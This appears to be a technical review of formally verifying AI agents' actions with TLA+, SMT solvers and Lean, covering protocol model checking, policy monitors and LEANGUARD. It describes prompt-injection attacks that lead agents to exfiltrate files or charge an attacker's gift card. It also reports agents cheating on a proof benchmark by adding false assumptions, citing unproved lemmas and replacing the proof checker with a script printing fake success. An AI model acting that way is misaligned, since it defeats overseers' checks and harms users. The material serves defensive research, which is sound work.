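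The 35 failures include both violations of a protocol's own rules and missing safeguards that its specification never required. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise the output of tools, yet five planted instructions passed through its reference library unchanged. In A2A, TLC found a trace in which an agent passes on more authority than it received. The specification doesn't forbid this, and Zheng and colleagues classify it as a missing safeguard, so the total partly reflects how demanding their checks are. One session-handling weakness in the MCP model did not reproduce in the real software, because the underlying HTTP layer compensated for it.

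Zheng and colleagues' larger contribution concerns combinations of protocols. They start from an attack demonstrated by Snyk Labs, a security research group. An agent fetches a web page through one MCP server and follows hidden instructions on the page to read a local file through a second server. The agent then sends the file's contents out through the first server. Each call is valid by itself, so checking either server alone would not reveal the attack.

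They studied such cases by joining pairs of models and adding actions for the bridge, the software that carries data from one protocol to the other. They checked 43 security obligations across eight combined models, and 30 failed. In the combined MCP and A2A model, for example, unsanitised tool output reaches the bridge, the bridge then gives an A2A agent more authority than it was originally granted, and neither protocol's log contains a complete record.

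The evidence for these 30 failures is weaker than the evidence for the MCP findings. Only nine of the 80 tests involved combined protocols. Those nine covered two of the eight pairings, and four of them only inspected code. In the other six pairings, the bridge exists only in the model, so a company whose bridge has its own checks might not have the problem. The earlier study had reported failures in 20 of 21 such invariants, so it was unclear whether they could ever pass. The second study added obligations that serve as positive controls. It also found that no protocol assigns responsibility for the bridge's security, so whoever builds a bridge must also write its invariants.

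### Repairing a protocol from its counterexamples

A counterexample also shows where a protocol needs repair. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 design the coordination between agents, then gave it TLC's counterexamples until TLC found no more. The model wrote in PlusCal, a pseudocode-like notation that is translated into TLA+. TLC checked that the agents never deadlocked, that no two held the same lock at once, and that no locks were still held or messages unread once all agents had finished.

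All 48 tasks eventually passed. The first design passed in 30 of them, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs each. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 addressed deadlocks. The nine tasks with locks but no messages all passed with the first design, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook solution that language models readily produce.

One task had seven agents writing a survey paper. TLC found a 97-step history that ended in deadlock. The data analyst had served each researcher once and stopped. A reviewer then asked one researcher for revisions, and the researcher sent a new request to the analyst. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps taking requests until every researcher reports being done. After a second repair, which fixed a similar fault in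 the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

Xia and colleagues then ran protocols on 15 tasks with weaker models as the agents. When the protocol had failed TLC, 31.1% of runs deadlocked or kept going without progress, compared with 14.1% when it had passed. Some runs still got stuck after the protocol had passed because the agents received it as a prompt. A monitor checked that each message and lock existed in the design, but it didn't enforce the order of steps, which TLC had verified.

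Across all 48 tasks, a stricter mediator that handled every lock and message itself reduced the share of stalled runs from 8.8% to 4.5%. But only 44.7% of its runs met every objective, compared with 81.5% under the looser monitor, since the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. For a spending limit, strict enforcement would probably still be better, because a late payment usually does less harm than an unauthorised one.

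### Full proofs by AI agents

TLC's result for TraceFix covers only a fixed number of agents and short message queues. A TLAPS proof has no such bounds, but until recently writing one took an expert a long time. Cheng and colleagues collected 265 properties from 95 TLA+ specifications, mostly of existing systems and protocols, to measure how well AI agents can write these proofs on their own. The agents work in TILAPIA, an environment that includes TLAPS, libraries of standard theorems and both model checkers.

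A typical task concerns etcd, a data store that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The agent must prove that two servers never lead in the same term, or round of leadership. This is true but not inductive, like s ≤ 100 in the reservation protocol. The proof needs a stronger invariant: each leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and that voter chose only one candidate, so two different servers can't both lead in the same term.

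For the main evaluation, Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose 70 hard properties from 12 specifications. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of them (44.3%) in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Sol's runs cost 329 dollars in total, or about 11 dollars for each property proved. The researchers had retired most of the other 195 properties because AI agents could already prove them. The retired set includes locks, resource allocators and two-phase commit, in which several parties agree to complete a transaction or abandon it. A reservation protocol for payments is much more like these than the hard cases, so current models could very likely write its proof.

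Most failed attempts were incomplete because agents didn't find a strong enough invariant, or proved useful lemmas but never connected them to the goal. In 537 attempts, they passed the whole theorem to an automatic prover without breaking it down. Finding a good abstraction mattered more than effort. On a detailed specification of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines and failed, while Astra proved two properties about leadership by treating both recorded votes and acknowledgements in transit as claims of support for a leader.

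Some agents also cheated. One added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, and another cited a lemma it had never proved. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved." TILAPIA therefore keeps the specification read-only, traces every lemma a proof relies on, and does the final check in a fresh environment with its own copy of the tools. Anyone who asks an AI agent to prove a monitor correct needs similar precautions.

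### What a passing model can miss

The number of states can grow too fast for TLC. Each agent in the two-agent race has three possible conditions, so the same race with n agents has 3ⁿ states, or 9 for two agents and about 3.5 billion for twenty. One of TraceFix's lock-only tasks had 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven.

When TLC kept timing out, TraceFix's repairs sometimes simplified the model by removing retries or branches. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this can drop behaviour the task was meant to have. They also reran five of the hardest protocols with queues of up to 3, 5 and 7 messages. Four passed at every limit, but the fifth timed out even at 3. It is still counted among the 48 verified tasks, so it must have been verified with a tighter bound, a simpler model or a longer search.

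Small constants keep the search manageable, but they can hide a fault. Suppose each agent in the faulty monitor pays 20 instead of 30. With two agents, TLC finds nothing wrong, because 60 + 20 + 20 is exactly 100. A third agent takes the total to 120. MongoDB's specification also had a fault that a small model hid: it allowed one transaction to use two routers that read the data as of different times. The model-checking set-up had only one router, so it could not reveal the violation. An AI agent found it while Cheng and colleagues were preparing their benchmark. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger constants were unnecessary for the failures they report. This is reasonable, since one counterexample is enough to show a failure, but a check that passes with three agents may fail with four.

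Liveness properties need a fairness condition, which Spec does not contain. Spec always allows stuttering, so it permits an execution in which an agent reserves money and then nothing ever happens again. That execution violates the property "every reservation is eventually paid or cancelled". Weak fairness of an action means that if the action stays possible, it eventually happens. Strong fairness also guarantees this for an action that keeps becoming possible and impossible again, such as taking a lock that others also use. Lamport notes that fairness makes no difference to invariants, so leaving it out does not affect the spending limit.

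A fairness condition can also assume too much. Weak fairness of Pay would make the property true, but it assumes that the agent always finishes what it starts, which a language model may not do. It is safer to assume fairness only for ordinary software, such as a timeout that cancels old reservations.

That timeout creates a new way to overspend. Suppose A reserves 30 and the monitor sends the payment, but the bank does not answer. The timeout cancels the reservation, and B then reserves and pays 40, bringing s to 100. If the bank now carries out A's payment, the total is 130. The reservation model cannot produce this history because Pay(30) requires a reservation that no longer exists, whereas the bank does not check r. TLC will report no violation until somebody adds an action for the late payment. Keeping the reservation until the bank confirms that it will not pay fixes the problem.

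PlusCal makes it easy to leave out a step by accident, because the modeler chooses where to put labels and everything between two labels counts as one indivisible step. If the check and the payment share a label, the race disappears from the model but remains in the program. AI-written models may also fail to match the code they describe.

Deliberately breaking the protocol helps confirm that TLC detects violations. *RECEIPT* (2026) does this for a protocol in which an agent sends commands to a program that may exit between any two steps. Five of seven properties fail without the protocol's rules, and all seven hold with them. The check also confirms that useful outcomes, such as a reply to a program that is still running, remain reachable, so the rules don't achieve safety by blocking everything. Tests on real processes, without a language model, reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders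 of events when the relevant rule was missing.

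## Encoding action preconditions for an SMT solver

TLC examines states one at a time, so a model has to keep amounts small. An SMT solver works on the formula and can determine in one query whether a condition is strong enough for every amount. A reference monitor can call the solver on each proposed action as it arrives, and the monitor's developers can run the solver on the whole policy before they deploy it.

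### How an SMT solver works

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory is a kind of data together with its rules, such as integers with addition, or strings. An SMT solver combines a search over true/false choices with a specialised procedure for each theory.

Bjørner (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, illustrates the search with a small formula about clothes:

(Tie ∨ Shirt) ∧ (¬Tie ∨ Shirt) ∧ (¬Tie ∨ ¬Shirt)

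The formula requires wearing a tie or a shirt, but never a tie without a shirt, and never both. Each bracket is a clause, and at least one of its alternatives must be true. Suppose the solver starts by setting Tie to true. The middle clause then forces Shirt to be true, and the last clause forces it to be false. The solver records this conflict as a new clause, ¬Tie, and backtracks. With Tie false, the first clause forces Shirt to be true, and all the clauses hold. The solver returns sat, with Shirt true and Tie false as the satisfying assignment. In a formula with thousands of choices, a single learned clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

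Suppose a formula requires that s = 60, that x = 70 and that the payment is permitted, and also that a payment is permitted only if s + x ≤ 100. The search treats each statement as a true/false variable and finds that they can all be true. It then passes s = 60, x = 70 and s + x ≤ 100 to the arithmetic procedure, which finds that they conflict. The solver adds a clause excluding that combination, which leaves no others to try, so it returns unsat.

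Z3 uses a version of the simplex method for linear arithmetic, which involves only sums and constant multiples of variables. For equality, it groups terms that must be equal and reports a conflict if the formula requires two terms in the same group to differ. It has separate procedures for strings, arrays and fixed-width machine numbers.

According to *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to use Z3, the solver returns "unknown" when its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time. Bjørner notes that no procedure can decide every formula that multiplies unknown integers together, so Z3 uses heuristics that may fail. Checking a spending limit requires only addition, but a rule that multiplies a price by a quantity is harder to check if both are unknown. In a monitor, the request usually fixes the quantity, which makes the formula easy again.

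### The payments rule in SMT-LIB

Most solvers accept SMT-LIB, a standard language that puts each operator before its arguments, so that s + x becomes `(+ s x)`. The payments rule takes a few lines:

```
(declare-const s Int)
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const permitted Bool)

; policy
(assert (= permitted (and (> x 0) (<= (+ s x) 100))))

; facts
(assert (= s 60))
(assert (= x 70))

; question
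(assert permitted)
(check-sat)
```

The `declare-const` lines introduce unknowns, `assert` adds a formula, and `check-sat` checks whether all the asserted formulas can be true together. Between two truth values, `=` means "exactly when", so a payment is permitted exactly when it is positive and fits the limit. The condition x > 0 is needed because a model might propose pay(−50), which would lower the recorded total and make room for more spending.

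The solver returns unsat for a payment of 70, so the monitor refuses it, and returns sat for a payment of 40. The policy stays the same across requests, while the adapter supplies the value of s and the tool call supplies x.

`Int` stands for a mathematical integer of any size. If the real program stores s in 64 bits, a huge x could make the sum overflow to a negative number, and this encoding would not reveal it. Detecting the overflow requires the solver's theory of fixed-width numbers.

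### Two ways to ask about an action

The last assertion in the example is one of two possible questions. Let P be the policy and F the facts.

- Query A: allow the action if P ∧ F ∧ permitted is satisfiable.
- Query B: allow the action only if P ∧ F ∧ ¬permitted is unsatisfiable.

Given what the monitor knows, query A tests whether the action could be permitted, and query B tests whether it must be. The two queries give the same answer when the facts are complete and the policy settles every case. They can differ when a fact is missing or the policy leaves a case open.

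Suppose the adapter fails to read today's total, so the line `(assert (= s 60))` is absent, and the agent proposes pay(40). Under Query A, the solver looks for any s that makes the payment acceptable, finds s = 0, and returns sat. The monitor then allows the payment, although the true total might be 90. It would even allow pay(1000), because s = −900 satisfies the formula. A boundary rule such as s ≥ 0, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends for quantities that can't be negative, would stop pay(1000) but not pay(40). Under Query B, the solver looks for an s that makes the payment unacceptable, finds one such as s = 61, and also returns sat. The monitor refuses the payment because sat means refusal under this query. Query B is therefore fail-closed when facts are missing.

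A gap in the policy has the same effect as a gap in the facts. Take the rule "cancellation within 24 hours is allowed", in the form a translator would naturally give it:

```
(=> (<= hours 24) cancelAllowed)
```

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is true whenever its condition is false. The condition is false at hour 30, so `cancelAllowed` can be either true or false. Query A allows the cancellation because the solver can make the variable true, and Query B blocks it because the solver can also make the variable false. A person reads the English sentence as ruling out later cancellations, but the formula doesn't.

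Replacing the implication with an equality, `(= cancelAllowed (<= hours 24))`, closes the gap for both queries. The equality must list every ground on which the policy permits cancellation, because it forbids cancellation on any ground left out. The alternative is to add an explicit prohibition for the remaining cases, as AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* advises when a policy accepts a claim it should reject.

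Query B refuses too much when a policy consists only of prohibitions. If the sole rule is "no cancellation after 24 hours", Query B refuses a cancellation at hour 10 because nothing in the policy implies that it is permitted. Query A handles this policy correctly. Anyone who adopts Query B must therefore write down what is permitted as well as what is forbidden. This is more work, but an omission then leads to a refusal that somebody will complain about rather than an unauthorised action.

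### Why consistency comes first

A monitor that uses Query B allows every request if the policy contradicts itself. Suppose the limit is a variable, and after an update the policy contains both `(= limit 100)` and `(= limit 50)`. No values satisfy the policy, so none satisfy the policy together with "not permitted". The solver therefore returns unsat for every request, and the monitor allows even a payment of a million. With Query A, the monitor would refuse every request, and someone would notice within minutes.

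Checking the policy once, before deployment, catches this example but not every conflict. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a conflict in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy denies a refund to anyone whose flight operated and who didn't travel, but a later passage grants one to passengers who were denied boarding. Translated into formulas, these rules are compatible for most passengers. But if a flight operated and a passenger didn't travel because the airline denied them boarding, the rules imply that the passenger is both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The monitor must therefore check that the policy is consistent with the facts of each request before it relies on Query B.

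A human reader resolves the conflict by treating the later passage as an exception, but a solver applies all the formulas at once, with no priority among them. The condition of the general rule therefore has to include the exception, so that no refund is due if the flight operated, the passenger didn't travel, and the airline did not deny boarding.

| Situation | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
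| s = 60, payment of 40 | Allows | Allows |
| s = 60, payment of 70 | Refuses | Refuses |
| s unknown, payment of 40 | Allows | Refuses |
| Cancellation at hour 30, policy has only "allowed within 24 hours" | Allows | Refuses |
| Cancellation at hour 10, policy has only "forbidden after 24 hours" | Allows | Refuses |
| Policy contradicts itself | Refuses | Allows |

A monitor can run both queries and allow the action only if A returns sat and B returns unsat. Query A also serves as the consistency check, since any values that satisfy its formula also satisfy the policy and the facts. If both queries return sat, a fact or a rule is missing, and if both return unsat, there is a contradiction.

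A monitor that implements Query A as "block on unsat, otherwise proceed" will also allow an action whenever the solver returns unknown. The code should instead check explicitly for the answer that permits the action and block the action on any other result.

### A solver in front of an airline agent

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses Z3 to check an agent's tool calls before they run, and measures the effect. The tests use the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy on matters such as cancellations, rebooking and compensation. τ²-bench is one of the customer-service benchmarks with permissive tools that *Reason Less, Verify More* examines.

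For each tool, a person writes a schema that lists the variables the check needs and names the one that determines whether the call is permitted. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o fills in the variables from the conversation and the call's arguments. The checker appends these values to the policy, asserts that the call is permitted, and runs Z3. This is Query A, because the call goes ahead if Z3 returns sat. If Z3 returns unsat, the checker blocks the call and gives the agent a minimal set of conflicting formulas as an explanation. The agent may revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

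Translating the policy into SMT-LIB took four attempts:

1. A language model wrote the SMT-LIB directly, using an existing framework called Proof of Thought. The output had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.
2. Z3's error messages went back to the model for repair. This produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code, but many essential rules were missing, so the policy allowed too much.
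3. Automated Reasoning checks, a service in Amazon Bedrock that extracts logical rules from documents, produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge put the coverage at around 95%. Many rules were still too loose. The cancellation rule was the one-way implication discussed above, and the solver let through cancellations after the 24 hours had passed.
4. The researchers added their own prompts to the Bedrock service and then edited the result by hand. They defined missing variables, converted timestamps, and found loose implications by running the benchmark and repairing what went wrong.

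Only the fourth version was good enough to use. Valid syntax was the easiest part, since Z3's error messages are enough to fix it. Z3 gives no error when a rule is missing or too weak, and Winston and colleagues conclude that someone has to review the translation by hand. They also tuned the policy on the same benchmark they used for evaluation, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

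The agent and the simulated customer ran on GPT-4.1, and each task ran four times. About half of the agent's write calls (calls that change data) were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct write calls with the checker. Overall task success improved slightly, and consistency improved more. When success was required in all four trials instead of one, the success rate fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it.

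A rate of 29% is high for a method based on formal logic. Winston and colleagues do not attribute the remaining invalid calls to particular causes, but the design suggests several. Query A allows a call whenever a fact is missing or a rule is too loose. The facts come from a language model that reads the conversation, so the solver may reason correctly from a false premise, such as a booking time that the customer made up. The count also appears to rely on the benchmark's list of expected calls. If it does, some of the invalid calls broke no rule but were still the wrong thing to do.

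### Two other checks on the same policy

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan and verifies it before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps with conditions on its branches. For every tool call, the verifier Dafny must prove that the facts known at that point imply the call's precondition. This check has the form of Query B. The verifier separately checks that the known facts at each step are satisfiable, since every precondition would follow trivially on a branch that can never run. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking and cancels if the result is at most 24. The verifier rejects this plan because the airline's policy also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip.

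Agents do not always follow their plans, so a monitor also checks each call against the specifications during execution. The airline policy came to 24 formulas, which a language model drafted and the researchers corrected. Without a guardrail, four newer models each committed between 11 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 29 violations on the 50 airline tasks, and with SOTERIA they committed none. That result is limited evidence for SOTERIA, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, and He and colleagues corrected some of those formulas and added others while auditing their results. The effect on task success is better evidence. Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the tasks without a violation when it had no guardrail and 88% with SOTERIA, because the verified plan gave it another way to proceed when the monitor blocked a call.

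*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that uses no solver. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims, and evaluates each rule directly in microseconds. On the airline tasks, 234 of 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) by an unguarded model with 26 billion parameters violated the encoded rules. With the gate, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). Winston and colleagues used a different model and a different measure, so the 2.6% and their 29% are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that reliable facts and tight rules matter more at this stage than the power of the solver, since checking s + x ≤ 100 is ordinary arithmetic once every variable has a value.

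Yu and colleagues also measured how often rules that a language model extracts from a policy document are defective. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 37% named real tools but could not work. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never do anything. A test for contradictions would not find this fault, because the rule is consistent and each refusal follows from it correctly. Yu and colleagues caught such rules by comparing each one with the list of tools and their arguments.

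### Checking a whole policy before deployment

A solver is more useful when the variables have no values yet. If the developers leave out the facts, a single query covers all possible requests. To find out whether a payment can pass the check and still break the limit, they ask for values that satisfy

s ≤ 100 ∧ x > 0 ∧ check(s, x) ∧ s + x > 100

If the check is the faulty condition x ≤ 40, the solver may return s = 61 and x = 40. If the check is s + x ≤ 100, the formula requires s + x to be both at most 100 and more than 100, so the solver returns unsat. This discharges the proof obligation for payments of every amount. To compare two versions of a check, the developers ask the solver for a request that one version accepts and the other rejects. For example, s + x ≤ 100 accepts a payment of 40 at s = 60, but s + x < 100 rejects it.

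Google offers this kind of analysis for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that its cloud service uses to control access. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) reports that evaluating a CEL expression takes nanoseconds to microseconds. Evaluation involves no solver. In August, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verification tool that translates CEL into formulas for Z3. Google built the tool because AI agents now write and rewrite policies, and an agent may produce a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

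One of Google's examples concerns a rule that opens ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent shortens it to

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), so the new version opens port 443 everywhere. The tool reports that the two versions are not equivalent and gives a case outside production as the counterexample. Tests that covered only production requests would have passed for both versions.

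Developers can also state an invariant as a set of assumptions and a conclusion that must follow from them. Google's example is a policy that decides which programs may run on a cluster of machines. The invariant assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The policy applies its conditions in order, and the first admits any privileged program bound for production before any condition about approval applies. Z3 returns a concrete request that violates the invariant, which is privileged, bound for production, without approval, and from a user in no groups. The check determines whether the policy can admit a request it should refuse, but someone must first specify which requests those are.

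Besides "verified" and "violated", the tool can report "inconclusive". It does this when an apparent violation depends on a custom function that it cannot translate, so that developers don't have to chase false alarms. It also limits how deeply it examines nested data. Developers can raise the limit, which makes checks slower. A "verified" result relies on Google's translation of CEL into formulas. If that translation handles an operator differently from the program that evaluates CEL in production, the proof covers the wrong behaviour.

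Unlike CEL policies, which are already code, Automated Reasoning checks start from a document in English, so Winston and colleagues could use them as a translator. The service extracts variables and rules from the document and flags conflicting rules and unused variables. An and colleagues explain that it can also generate test cases with a solver. Each case's outcome under the extracted policy is already proved, so if a reviewer expected a different outcome, the error is in the extracted rules.

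Once a company deploys the policy, the service checks what a chatbot tells customers. Several language models translate the question and answer into premises and a claim, and by default the service accepts a translation only if all of them agree. A solver then applies the conditions below in order, where M is the policy, Q the premises and C the claim:

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M implies that Q is false |
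| Invalid | M and Q together imply that C is false |
| Valid | M and Q together imply C |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor its negation follows |

The "Valid" result comes from applying Query B to a claim. The service tests for contradictions first, which is how it detected the conflict in Ryanair's policy. The "Satisfiable" result covers the cases that Query A would wrongly allow.

An and colleagues show the benefit with a park's price list. A chatbot tells a senior visitor that $35.40 is not enough for admission in the low season. The full senior discount brings the price to $35.75, but a visitor who uses 15 of the credits the park sells at a reduced rate pays $35.34 in total, even though using credits lowers the discount. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable", because the answer depends on whether the visitor uses credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both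 accepted the chatbot's answer.

Translation is again the weak point. An and colleagues tested the service on questions about policy documents, using uncorrected, automatically extracted rules. They report 99.4% "soundness", the proportion of all decisions that are not false approvals (10 of the 1,689 decisions were). A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%). *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS article for start-ups, states that over 99% of answers flagged as valid were correct. By An and colleagues' figures, the proportion was 94.4%, since 10 of 179 approvals were wrong.

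Several hours of human review and revision of the Ryanair policy reduced false approvals from 2 to 0 in 62 test cases and raised the share of valid answers that the service approved from 25% to 45.5%. The test was small, and only a third of the cases were held out, so the rest may have influenced the revision.

The service returns findings and leaves the application to act on them, so it is not a reference monitor. It also does not protect against prompt injection, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, and it ignores anything that the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim an extension, and the claim may be found valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. For tool calls, AWS has a separate gateway that enforces rules written in the policy language Cedar and uses automated reasoning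 before deployment to flag policies that would permit or refuse everything.

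## Proving the action check correct in Lean

An SMT solver can prove that a condition protects the spending limit, but a separate program usually evaluates that condition in production. The proof may then not hold for the running program, as with Google's tool for CEL. Lean avoids this problem because it is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A developer can write the check in Lean, prove theorems about it, then compile the same definition to C and run it.

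### A monitor and its theorem

The reservation protocol for the payments example, where s is the amount spent and r the amount reserved, fits in a short file:

```lean
structure State where
  s : Int
  r : Int

inductive Action where
  | reserve (x : Int)
  | pay (x : Int)
  | cancel (x : Int)

def step (st : State) (a : Action) : State :=
  match a with
  | .reserve x =>
    if 0 < x ∧ st.s + st.r + x ≤ 100 then ⟨st.s, st.r + x⟩ else st
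  | .pay x =>
    if 0 < x ∧ x ≤ st.r then ⟨st.s + x, st.r - x⟩ else st
  | .cancel x =>
    if 0 < x ∧ x ≤ st.r then ⟨st.s, st.r - x⟩ else st

theorem step_keeps_limit (st : State) (a : Action)
    (h : st.s + st.r ≤ 100) :
    (step st a).s + (step st a).r ≤ 100 := by
  cases a <;> simp only [step] <;> split <;> (try dsimp only) <;> omega
```

The function `step` takes a state and a proposed action and returns the next state. If the precondition fails, it refuses the action by returning the old state. The theorem is that, for every state and action, if s + r is at most 100 before the step, it is at most 100 afterwards. This is the step obligation Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′, with the runnable function `step` in place of the formula Next.

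The last line is the proof. `cases a` treats the three kinds of action separately, `simp only [step]` replaces the function's name with its definition, and `split` separates the case where the precondition holds from the case where it fails. After `dsimp` simplifies the result, only linear arithmetic remains, which `omega` proves automatically. If someone deletes `st.s + st.r + x ≤ 100` from the code, `omega` fails and Lean rejects the theorem.

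A second theorem extends the result to any sequence of actions:

```lean
theorem run_keeps_limit (acts : List Action) (st : State)
    (h : st.s + st.r ≤ 100) :
    (acts.foldl step st).s + (acts.foldl step st).r ≤ 100 := by
  induction acts generalizing st with
  | nil => exact h
  | cons a rest ih => exact ih (step st a) (step_keeps_limit st a h)
```

Here `foldl` applies `step` to each action in turn. The proof is by induction on the list. An empty list changes nothing, and for a nonempty list, the earlier theorem covers the first action and the induction hypothesis `ih` covers the rest.

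As in the TLA+ version, the spending limit also requires r ≥ 0, and the same proofs work for that statement. Lean's `Int` cannot overflow, even in the compiled program, because it has no largest value. But `step` only does the bookkeeping. Other code has to send the payment if and only if `step` accepts it, and Lean's compiler has to translate `step` correctly, so both belong to the trusted base.

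### How LEANGUARD reaches a decision

LEANGUARD, which Sankar and colleagues presented in November 2026, applies this approach to customer-service rules. In one example, a customer asks a shop's agent to exchange an item. A tool's output contains a planted instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card, and an unguarded agent follows it. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. After the agent asks the customer and resubmits the call, LEANGUARD allows it.

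An adapter supplies the facts for this decision by taking a snapshot of the shop's database for each proposed call. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note that the customer has already agreed has no effect. Each snapshot includes a revision, a fingerprint of the data the decision depends on.

A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. A permit puts an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid rules an action out. If p₁ to pₖ are the permits that apply to a call, r₁ to rₘ the requirements and f₁ to fₙ the forbids, the admission formula is

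allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ ErrorFree

If no permit is satisfied, the first bracket is false, so LEANGUARD refuses the action by default. A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement or a forbid that applies.

ErrorFree makes the formula fail-closed. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments from frozen accounts, and the adapter can't read whether an account is frozen. If the evaluator treated the missing fact as false, "not frozen" would be true and the payment would go through. LEANGUARD distinguishes an error from a false answer and allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

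Rules about history use three operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS p | p held at the preceding relevant event | The last event on this order was a read |
| ONCE p | An event satisfying p occurred earlier | The customer has logged in |
| SINCE p q | p has held continuously since an event satisfying q | Nobody has changed the order since the customer saw it |

A policy author can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or resource. Without the second restriction, reading one order could satisfy the rule for changing another.

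### What the theorem about LEANGUARD covers

An evaluator for such operators can easily contain a mistake, for example at the edge of a time window. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the policy language's meaning separately in LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic. That logic normally describes the future, so they ordered the history from newest event to oldest. In this order, ONCE becomes "eventually", PREVIOUS becomes "next", and SINCE becomes "until".

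Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the reversed history satisfies the LeanLTL version. They extended the proof to the whole admission formula, including its error condition. Lean checks these proofs when a developer builds the policy, so no proof search takes place during a call. Lean accepts unfinished proofs marked with the placeholder `sorry` and gives only a warning, so a script rejects any exported theorem that depends on `sorry`. Sankar and colleagues contrast their work with earlier guards such as the Lean-Agent Protocol, which checks financial agents' actions against Lean policies but has no such proof about its decision procedure.

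The theorem is about the policy language, so it holds for bad policies as well as good ones. If a policy's author forgets the spending limit, LEANGUARD will enforce the policy without one. Guaranteeing a particular invariant takes a further theorem about the policy itself, like `step_keeps_limit` above. Sankar and colleagues proved one such theorem for a policy template used in their security tests. The template admits a call only if the tool has a reviewed description and valid grants cover everything the call would do. If the call needs approval, it must also have a confirmation that no earlier call has used.

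The runtime around the formula tracks whether a permitted action took effect. It records a dispatch reservation before it calls the tool, then records success, failure or an unknown outcome. An operation with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and any quota it used. In the payments example, this prevents the overspending that a late bank payment caused.

Customer consent works in a similar way. The software builds a proposal from the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the snapshot's revision and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only for that proposal, and only once, so consent to a refund of 40 can't authorise a refund of 70 or a second refund of 40. The proof covers the existence of an unused confirmation, but not the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation record. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and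 sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the customer's limit on the payment.

### Results on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They formalised the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. Each model attempted each of 278 tasks three times, once without a guard, once with a guard that only reported a refusal, and once with a guard that also returned the failed rule and a hint as feedback.

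The evaluation also used DTap, a prompt-injection benchmark with 199 tools in seven domains. "Direct" attacks come through the user's instructions, and "indirect" attacks come through material the agent reads. The DTap evaluation did not include a run with bare refusals.

| Measure | No guard | Bare refusal | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench runs with a violation, according to a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
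| Direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | – | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 22.3% | – | 3.8% |
| Attacks through text alone that succeed | 41.0% | – | 30.2% |
| Harmless DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | – | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, unguarded agents executed at least 33 data-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true count may be higher because a recording doesn't show whether the customer would have confirmed. With LEANGUARD, the agents executed none. This follows from the design, since a violation is defined as a call that the same policy refuses, but the replay does confirm that the surrounding software never sent a refused call.

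LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls in its two sets of runs, but not all of them would have done harm. In 534 of them, the agent tried to use a tool for which its policy has no permit, nearly always a tool on the customer's own device. Such calls had no effect even in the unguarded runs.

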